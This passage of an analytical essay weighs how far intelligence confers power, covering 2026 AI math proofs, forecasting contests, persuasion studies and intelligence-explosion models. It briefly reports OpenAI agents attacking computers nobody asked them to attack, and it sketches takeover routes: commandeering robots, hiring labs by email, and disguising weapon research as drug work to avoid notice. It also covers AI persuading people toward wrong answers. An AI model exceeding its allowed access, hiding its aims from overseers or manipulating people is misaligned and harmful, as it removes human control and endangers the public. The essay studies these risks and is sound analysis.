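Narayanan and Kapoor build a general argument on this last point. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people often confuse it with intelligence. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool. They therefore compare AI alone with people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent. They make exceptions for a few tasks such as chess, where speed matters so much that a human partner adds almost nothing. They expect AI to have no such advantage in most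 other fields, including election forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is a good answer to anyone who infers power directly from intelligence, because people can decide how much access to give an AI. They recommend methods that engineers already use, such as giving each program only the access it needs and shutting it down automatically when it crosses a safety limit.

But AI-assisted people are only as powerful as this suggests if the AI is helping them. Someone who consults a chess program wins by copying moves they may not understand, and would lose if the program deliberately chose subtly bad ones. Limits on access can also fail. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei cites the incident as a reason to slow AI development.

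An AI might not need a body to gain power either. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei points out that it could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, and that people already do plenty of work for someone they have never met. An AI with money could hire a laboratory by email. That part of the scenario Kelly quoted was realistic even in 2008.

The history of technology does not clearly support either side, because the tools that made people powerful took a great deal of thinking as well as experiments and materials. A million copies of an AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, would do 50 million years of thinking every year. How much power they gained would depend on how quickly they could run experiments and get materials.

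### Which bottlenecks delay and which prevent

Faster thinking can save a lot of time in research without speeding up the experiments. Suppose a project needs 20 week-long experiments in a row, and human researchers spend a month after each one analysing the results and planning the next. The project will take them about two years. An AI that did the analysis and planning in minutes would finish in 20 weeks. Its copies could run a thousand such projects at once if they had a thousand laboratories, but each project would still take 20 weeks.

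A reader in a forum discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubted that anyone could be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks can't be avoided. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to find ways around the bottlenecks over time. For example, an AI might develop a test on cells that gives the same answer as a long experiment on animals. In 2024 he wrote that AI's ability to build better AI would matter less than people imagine, because other inputs would limit its effects. By September 2026 he thought this ability had been making AI advance "drastically faster" since about the summer. However, AI research may be unusual because its experiments run on computers.

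Slow cells, long trials, unbuilt factories and cautious regulators would delay a patient agent that could keep working, but they would not stop it. The delays can be long. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise workers. An AI that ran its own factories would not have to wait for people to change their habits, but it would have to get the factories.

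Lost evidence, chaos and the laws of physics set limits that waiting does not remove. The need for human permission can be a lasting limit or only a delay. A law against an experiment prevents it if people can enforce the law everywhere, and otherwise only delays it.

In a contest, however, a delay can be enough to stop an AI. Suppose it needed three years of laboratory work to develop a weapon. People who noticed after one year could shut the laboratories down, but if the work looked like ordinary drug research, they might not notice until it was finished. Amodei writes of "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power", even though he expects slow experiments to limit progress in medicine. The two views are compatible because being faster than everyone else makes rivals easier to beat but doesn't make a disease easier to cure.

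## How far beyond people do AI systems go when they are measured?

Better thinking may help more in some fields than in others, so the best evidence of how far AI can surpass people comes from fields where researchers have compared it with human experts. In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, but they only matched the best humans at forecasting world events. In experiments on persuasion, AI did somewhat better than ordinary people. These results bear on the human-relative version of the claim, and forecasting also tests how much anyone can infer about the world from limited evidence.

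### Why some experts are barely better than beginners

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* answers critics who think that extra intelligence soon stops helping because, in an unpredictable world, the number of possibilities a planner must consider grows exponentially. Sotala replies that the existence of limits to prediction doesn't show that humans are close to them. To judge how much room for improvement is left, he asks what makes human experts good.

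Research suggests that experts mostly recognise situations instead of reasoning through them. Sotala retells the story of a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for a small fire. Something felt wrong, so he ordered everyone out, and then the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know about, and at first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

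People learn to do this only if they practise a lot and find out whether they were right. Sotala cites a 1992 list by James Shanteau in which expert weather forecasters, chess players, mathematicians and test pilots perform well, while court judges, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers perform badly. A weather forecaster does much the same task every day and soon sees the result. A parole officer may wait years for a result, and never learns what a prisoner who stayed in jail would have done.

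A poor human record could therefore mean that nobody can predict the outcomes, so a superintelligence would do badly too. It could also mean that people had too little feedback to learn from, which would leave a lot of room for improvement. An AI can get far more practice than a person, but only where something can check its answers.

### Mathematics in 2026

Answers can be checked more reliably in mathematics than in any other demanding field. A program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and quickly find out which ones work.

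In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about which polynomial functions can be reversed. A colleague had suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In September, an OpenAI model showed that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that this settled one of the Clay institute's million-dollar problems, only the second to be solved. In October, OpenAI released more than 370 results at once.

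The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros that matter of a certain function lie on a single line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians had proved the hypothesis for at least 41.6% of them. In August, a research version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2% after an Anthropic employee challenged it to attempt the full proof.

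Few people expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters were still predicting 2035 a week earlier. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner the night before at which someone asked whether a proof was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

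The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, so nobody could referee it in the usual way. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it in about a day. They confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than a similar-looking one, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. Two of those programs have been formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof. People can therefore be confident in a result that none of them fully understands yet.

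### What the mathematicians contributed

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, because Alpöge guided Claude for months. Alpöge found a simpler problem to imitate and steered Claude towards a similar setting. Claude then carried the argument into areas of mathematics that he had not mastered. Marcus is right that nobody typed "solve Riemann" and got the answer, but that doesn't show how much guidance the proof needed. Other results needed very little. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

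People also contributed little to a new method for connecting every point in a network with the smallest total length of links. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved a problem that had been open for decades. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified the work.

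The number of steps in their method is proportional to the number of possible links. Every method has to look at each link at least once, so no other method could be faster by more than a constant factor, and AI has essentially reached the limit on this problem. There was hardly any practical room for improvement, though, because a method from 2000 was slower only by a slowly growing factor that stays below five for any network that could physically exist. So an AI can far outdo human experts on a hard problem and still change very little outside their field.

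Understanding the new proofs is a separate task, which people have barely started. One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career trying to prove. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Moshkovitz, his wife, could not read the paper without an AI's help and described its central construction as "some alien craziness". She still suspects that a more natural proof exists. If she is right, the proof is strange more because of how this AI searched than because of how deep the problem is.

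### Proofs about what computers cannot do

Some of the new theorems set limits that also apply to AI. The Unique Games result implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method provides is NP-hard. This weakens, but only for the worst cases, Gwern's reply to the complexity argument that an agent can settle for approximate answers. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that a proof of a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis made in 2009 rules out one type of dramatic quantum speedup.

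On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of another conjecture from the 1970s, about a quantity called the permanent. To calculate it for an n-by-n grid of numbers, one adds up products of n entries, taking one from each row and column. Computers can quickly calculate the determinant, which uses the same products but subtracts some of them. Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably fast method exists for the permanent if the computer can only add and multiply. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

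exp(c (log n)^(4/3)),

where c is a positive constant. Any fixed power of n can be written as exp(k log n), so this eventually overtakes every one of them. It is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method takes, and the true minimum could be anywhere between. OpenAI's version has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3, so its bound is slightly weaker.

Other supposed limits turned out not to exist. The Star's *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved a longstanding hypothesis that certain problems would always be hard to solve quickly. Expert opinion about a limit is therefore weaker evidence than a proof. AI's record in mathematics does show that the best humans were well below the limit of what is possible. But mathematicians already have all the evidence they need, so that record doesn't show how much an AI could learn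 about a world it can only partly observe.

### A prediction about forecasting

Forecasting directly tests how much can be inferred from limited evidence, because forecasts can be checked against events. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They think most of the remaining error is irreducible, so trained people are already close to the best possible accuracy. Chaos is one possible cause. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

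Alexander quotes the passage in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others and has not found a decisive refutation. It is also a good prediction in that it could clearly fail.

### Bots against professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. A negative score means the professionals were ahead. All the scores except the last are from Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*.

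| Contest | Bots' average score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Statistical tie |

The summer score comes from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which Metaculus published in December 2026. The scores use the logarithmic rule for grading forecasts, multiplied by 100. A 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%. With a 1.25-point lead, the professionals would give it 50.6% when the bots gave it 50%.

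Metaculus reports that in the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters beat the bots by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00001). By spring 2026, chance could easily explain their lead (p = 0.247), even though that contest was large, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Each contest used different questions, so the series is only a rough guide to progress. The bots seemed to get worse during the first half of 2025, for example, but this probably reflects differences in the questions more than changes in the bots.

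People and bots also compete individually in the Metaculus Cup. In the spring of 2026, two humans finished ahead of a bot from Preseen, a company. Metaculus forecasters then put the chance that a bot would win the summer cup at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten. In September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time any AI had won, the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

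A single cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. When Alexander checked the summer standings partway through, only two of the spring's top ten humans were in the top ten again, and Preseen's bot had fallen to 40th. Standard models with little extra help had done much worse than the specialised bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd in the spring cup. That was in the top 3% of all 1,130 entrants, but only about average among the 54 who answered most of the questions.

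### How good is "as good as the best humans"?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In the summer of 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them. The system also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Those questions are often about one-off events, so they require more judgement than extending a series of economic data. The institute says the results fit parity better than a clear AI lead.

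The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, and that many of the market questions could be answered from sports or climate records. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells human forecasts, but its objections are reasonable. The first objection matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction because that prediction was mainly about teams.

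Good Judgment also complains that some models may only be copying the market price. Forecasts by the older model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been given. *The copier line* tests how well a forecaster that only copied the market price would have done on ForecastBench. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Matching the best humans is therefore weak evidence of independent insight, because a bot can do it by repeating what human bettors already think.

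It may still be possible to beat a market. A founder told Alexander that his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. A small edge, far short of near-omniscience, could be enough to do this. Suppose a bot keeps finding bets priced as if the chance were 50% when it is 54%. If it stakes 8% of its money each time, which maximises long-run growth, its money will typically grow by about 0.32% per bet. Turning $35 into $2 million would then take about 3,400 bets, or 16 a day over the seven months, ignoring fees.

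The founder did not expect to repeat the feat, because Kalshi offers only so much easy money and the AI had already taken it. Alexander thinks speed and diligence explain much of the profit in cases like this. A skilled human might need hours to find one mispriced bet, while an AI can look at hundreds of markets a week.

### A ceiling or a crossing?

We would expect AI to match human forecasters if humans were already near the limit of possible accuracy, but we would also expect it for a while if AI were on its way past them. A single measurement taken at parity can't distinguish between these cases.

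The Metaculus scores are too imprecise to show whether the bots' progress is levelling off. The bots gained about 19 points in the year to spring 2026, then about one point between spring and summer. The spring score alone was uncertain by more than three points in either direction, so the smaller gain might be the start of a plateau, or the bots might have kept improving steadily by several points.

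Alexander proposes waiting to see whether AI systems' forecasting ability levels off around the human maximum. If it does, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term. If it keeps improving, he thinks people should worry that the same will happen with other skills. In July 2026 he expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

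This test would be more informative if AI kept improving. A clear and lasting lead over the best human teams would refute the idea that people were already performing as well as possible. A plateau could have other causes, such as bots copying human prices or getting too little feedback on questions that take months to resolve. Hiding the prices from both sides could test the copying explanation.

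Alexander's later Astral Codex Ten post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, discusses how accurate forecasting might become. Daniel Reeves, who expects a plateau, points to a study he co-wrote in 2010, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film revenues by only 3% to 6%. Perhaps the simple models had already captured most of what anyone could know.

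Alexander replies that sport is a poor guide because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep results unpredictable, since people wouldn't watch a game whose winner was obvious in advance. Geopolitical questions leave more room for forecasting skill. On the Brier score, a standard measure of squared error, the markets in Reeves's study improved on a 50% guess by about 0.04, while Metaculus's professionals improve on it by 0.13.

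He then makes three rough guesses at the ceiling, on a scale where an average person scores 0, a professional about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100:

| Assumption | Best possible score | Average forecast for an event that will happen, if the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves on the best humans as much as markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
| AI improves on them as much as the best human team improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
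| Human forecasters are as far below the ceiling as human chess champions are | 85 | 62% |

These are rough calculations, as Alexander admits, and the chess comparison is especially shaky. He assumes that the best players are about three pawns short of perfect play, but Leela's matches showed how much such a figure depends on training and time limits. He gives 70% odds that AI will go far beyond top humans, yet even his highest guess is far from near-omniscience. Under that guess, when an event the market gave a 50% chance went on to happen, the best possible forecaster would have given it 62% on average.

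*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines a Brier Index on which always answering "50%" scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. Superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems at the time scored 67.9%. An omniscient being would score 100%, but nobody knows how far above 70.6% a being with limited evidence could score.

### Changing people's minds

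Persuasion is a test of power, because an AI that could talk people into anything would hardly need a body or money. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiment with AI published by 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to one of the models remained a month later.

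Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added much less. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This looks more like ordinary persuasion, with many claims and some of them inaccurate, than like mind control.

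People change their minds less about choices they care about. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for a candidate before real elections. In the United States in 2024, a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points. These are large effects for political persuasion, but the experiments measured what people said about the candidates, not how they voted.

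Participants in both experiments lost nothing by changing their answers, but those in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) could lose money. They took a quiz with a bonus for accuracy while either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders could also earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants chose the suggested answer about 68% of the time with Claude and 60% with a human. They earned less when Claude argued for wrong answers.

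That is the closest of the three to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but does not refute it. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained professionals. The quiz takers believed something false about a trivia question, with little to lose and no time to look up the answer. They didn't knowingly act against their interests. Persuading a guard to open a door she knows must stay shut would be much harder.

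All three experiments used models that are now well behind the best, so current systems may be more persuasive. But AI systems may get less feedback on persuasion than on mathematics. An AI can find out in seconds whether a proof works, but it would need to test its approaches on many people to learn what makes people betray their employers.

### What the measurements say about each version

The literal version fails on forecasting alone, since the best forecasters, human or AI, are far from perfect foresight. The physics-limited version depends largely on whether much better reasoning would remove most of the remaining error, and the forecasting results so far give no sign that it would. Today's systems are not superintelligent, so these results don't refute that version, but they don't support it either.

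The best support for the human-relative version comes from mathematics, where human ability was not a natural stopping point and AI passed it faster than forecasters expected. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. That condition excludes a lot. People can test a program or a proof in minutes, but a ten-year political strategy can be tried only once, so nobody can see what a different choice would have done.

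However, an AI may not need superhuman insight in every field to gain a large advantage. The Kalshi bot could have made its fortune with forecasts only a few points better than the market's, because it could place so many bets. An AI that is only modestly more persuasive than people could hold millions of conversations at once. Contests that compare single forecasts or conversations don't measure this difference in scale.

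## Does the intelligence-explosion argument need unlimited returns to intelligence?

If AI becomes good at anything people can test, as Yudkowsky expects, it should also become good at building AI. That could set off the intelligence explosion that Good predicted, in which each machine designs a better one. This argument needs returns to intelligence to hold up only until machines are well past the best humans. Critics often object that nothing can improve without limit, which is true but refutes only the literal version of the claim.

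### The argument in numbered premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), and Yudkowsky examined its weakest step in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Their versions differ in detail, but they combine into something like this:

1. People will build an AI that is at least as good at designing AI as the best human researchers.
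2. Such an AI would greatly speed up AI research, because thinking is the main input to it.
3. Each improved system would be better at making the next improvement, and the gains would not shrink too fast from one round to the next.
4. The best possible AI is far more capable than any human.
5. Nothing else, such as a war or a law, would stop the process early.
6. So AI far more capable than any human will follow soon after the AI in premise 1.

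The assumptions about the power of intelligence are in premises 2, 3 and 4, none of which refers to omniscience or omnipotence. Premise 4 requires the limit on intelligence to be far above the human level, but that limit could still be far below what physics allows. By "soon after", Chalmers meant within decades, which leaves time for many slow experiments.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If each generation of AI is 10% more capable than the last, the 50th is about 117 times as capable as the system that started the process. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

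In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky treats this as a question about reinvestment, meaning whether an AI gains enough ability from one improvement to make the next. Part of his evidence comes from evolution. Large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should enlarge them only while the benefits outweigh that energy use. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, he summarises his conclusion that the returns to brain size were increasing over the last few million years of human ancestry. That is some evidence against a barrier just above ape intelligence, but it doesn't show what happens above human intelligence.

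### A simple growth model

Let I be the ability of an AI system, and suppose it improves itself at the rate

dI/dt = I^p, starting from I = 1.

The exponent p represents the returns to intelligence. When p is 1, doubling the system's ability doubles its rate of improvement. When p is 0.5, doubling its ability raises the rate by only 41%, and when p is 1.5, the rate nearly triples. The solutions are

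- I = (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5, which gives 36 at time 10;
- I = e^t for p = 1, which gives about 22,000 at time 10;
- I = 1/(1 − t/2)² for p = 1.5, which becomes infinite at time 2.

Nothing real becomes infinitely capable, so the model needs a ceiling, K. Multiplying the growth rate by (1 − I/K) leaves early growth almost unchanged if K is large, and slows it to zero as I approaches K. The table shows how long the system takes to reach 90% of each of three ceilings.

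| Returns | Ceiling K = 2 | Ceiling K = 1,000 | Ceiling K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 2.7 | 113 | 3,635 |
| p = 1 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 16 |
| p = 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.05 | 2.002 |

The system's final ability depends only on the ceiling, K, and p affects only how long the system takes to get there. With p = 1.5 and a ceiling of 2, the system goes through an "explosion" that doesn't quite double its ability. With p = 0.5 and a ceiling of a million, it ends up almost a million times as capable as it began, but if the unit of time is a year, that takes more than 3,000 years. So we can't infer fast growth from a high ceiling, or a low ceiling from slow growth.

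### Why improvement takes time

The model treats improvement as continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in steps. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time". He proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

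This can't happen if there is a shortest possible generation time. Suppose the unit of time in the growth model is a year, p is 1.5 and each new system takes three months to train. Ability after two years is then about 18 instead of infinite, though it still reaches about 1,700 a year later.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. He sketches an explosion in which growth speeds up as machines take over the research, settles at a fast but steady percentage rate, and then levels off. This does not reassure him, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year. According to an interview summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks self-improving AI probably won't set off an explosion, though he considers one a credible possibility.

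### Chollet on situation and linear progress

Chollet disputed premise 2 in a 2017 essay. Besides appealing to the "no free lunch" theorem, he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, and a culture and its tools. A smart human raised in the jungle, he wrote, "is but a hairless ape". He concluded that improving only an AI's brain would achieve as little as speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. He added that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

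Yudkowsky found that last claim startling. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster, but who had ordinary computers and no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold instead of 1,000-fold, but that it would hardly stay the same. Chollet's claim requires almost no speed-up. Yudkowsky also pointed out that needing some experience is different from needing a lot of it. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human Go player after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games.

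Go is an easy case because a computer can simulate it perfectly. AI research is harder because a researcher has to train a model to find out how well it works. But that experiment also runs on a computer, so AI research depends less on the outside world than medicine does. Chollet's objection therefore applies more to an AI that has to learn biology or politics than to one learning to build AI.

Chollet's other main objection is that science already improves itself and yet progresses linearly. He thought physicists had achieved no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, even though better tools should have helped them. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed human bureaucracy. He also cited the growth of the world economy against Chollet's wider claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially in practice. That growth does refute the wider claim,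 but not the narrower one about science, because an economy can also grow by adding people and machines.

Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who doubts that superintelligence would help much with long-term planning, took a position between them. He agreed with Chollet that people have rarely changed history through intelligence alone. But he thought scientific progress had been accelerating, because scientists use their discoveries to make more discoveries, as when quantum physics helps engineers build better computers. He wrote that simulating average humans would also speed up discovery if there were enough of them and they ran fast enough.

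Even if Chollet is right that progress is linear, premise 2 could still hold, because a linear process running ten times as fast would produce ten years of progress in one year.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more systematic case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The hypothesis he attacks is demanding: AI systems improve their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate, for long enough to become vastly more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons for doubt:

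- A claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find.
- A process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows.
- Computers run into physical and financial limits.
- Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

There is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that keeping up Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But over the same period, that number grew more than a millionfold. If chips had been doing the research, the supply of researchers would have grown far faster than the need for them. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can speed up even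 while each improvement takes more work, if the capacity to do the work grows faster.

Thorstad's point about chess depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. Ord notes that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by ten every decade. Ord thinks there may be no fact about which scale is right, in which case a graph of past progress can support either side. This weakens Thorstad's fifth reason, but it also makes premise 3 harder to establish.

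Thorstad was right to ask for evidence. When he first circulated the paper, in 2022, there was little data on how quickly research effort improves AI. There is more now, though it mostly concerns software.

### Do the returns shrink too fast?

In a software-driven explosion, AI would improve the programs, training methods and data behind AI while the stock of chips stayed the same. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The important quantity is r, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose r is 1.2. Doubling the effort then makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, and the next round begins with more than double the effort. If r is 0.8, the same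 doubling yields only 1.7 times as many researchers, and progress gradually slows. (r is not the same number as p in the growth model, but growth starts to accelerate when either one exceeds 1.)

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. Their paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and they stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

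These estimates describe past research, when the easiest improvements were still available, and r could fall as software approaches its ceiling. Ord warns that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns can be strong at one stage and weak at a later one.

### Would computing power run out first?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a millionfold increase in thinking might do little good without more chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour, and got opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model, labour is a good substitute for computing power, so an explosion could go ahead on existing chips. Under the other model's assumption that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, labour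 can hardly replace computing power, so extra thinking is almost useless without more chips.

It isn't clear which model is right. A technique that helps a small system may fail in a large one, which is a reason to run big experiments. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, as Chan and colleagues point out, and AI might get better at this. Training time could also slow progress, since a large training run can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson think there are workarounds, and companies can already improve a finished model without training a new one from scratch.

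A shortage of chips would slow the explosion but not refute the whole argument, because AI might also design better chips and run the factories that make them. That loop takes years instead of months, so premise 2 would be only partly true and people would have more time to respond.

### How high is the ceiling?

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) tried to estimate how much room AI has to improve. They measured it in "effective compute", which counts a tenfold gain in software efficiency as equal to having ten times as many chips.

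Their estimate for software starts from the human brain. They estimated that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime, and assumed that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹. If each operation were equally useful, the brain would learn 100,000 times more efficiently, so software could improve by at least that much, or five factors of ten. Brains are not optimal learners either, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution searched for designs blindly. Allowing for this adds another 4 to 12 factors of ten, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

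| Source of improvement | Estimated room for growth |
|---|---|
| Software | About 10¹³ times |
| Chip technology, up to Landauer's limit on ordinary computing | About 10⁶ times |
| Making more chips, powered from Earth | About 10⁵ times |
| Powering them with all the Sun's output | A further 10⁹ times |

Davidson and colleagues call this a rough note, and the figure for software could easily be wrong by several factors of ten. It also measures computing rather than ability. If each tenfold increase in effective compute raised an AI's ability by the same modest amount, 13 of them would produce 13 modest gains, not a mind ten trillion times as capable as today's. Still, the gains so far have been large. GPT-2 often struggled to write a coherent page, and GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much computing power in training. Thirteen tenfold increases would be enough to repeat that increase three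 times.

In practice, the ceiling could be lower. Ord lists several places where an explosion might stop, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and the point where training data run out. He complains that people sometimes assume an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. He writes that even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments and could lose an unbalanced game.

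### How good is AI at AI research?

Premise 1 is closer to being true than it was when Chollet and Thorstad wrote. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's research and development carried out by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their skills were uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

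Naam once argued that computational complexity would prevent an explosion, but his objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) is more empirical. He compares the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with projections from standard tests, and finds the projections 33 and 41 times too long. Real work is messier than a test, so this is a good reason to distrust forecasts that rely on tests alone. But the gap affects how soon AI could automate research, not what would happen afterwards. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

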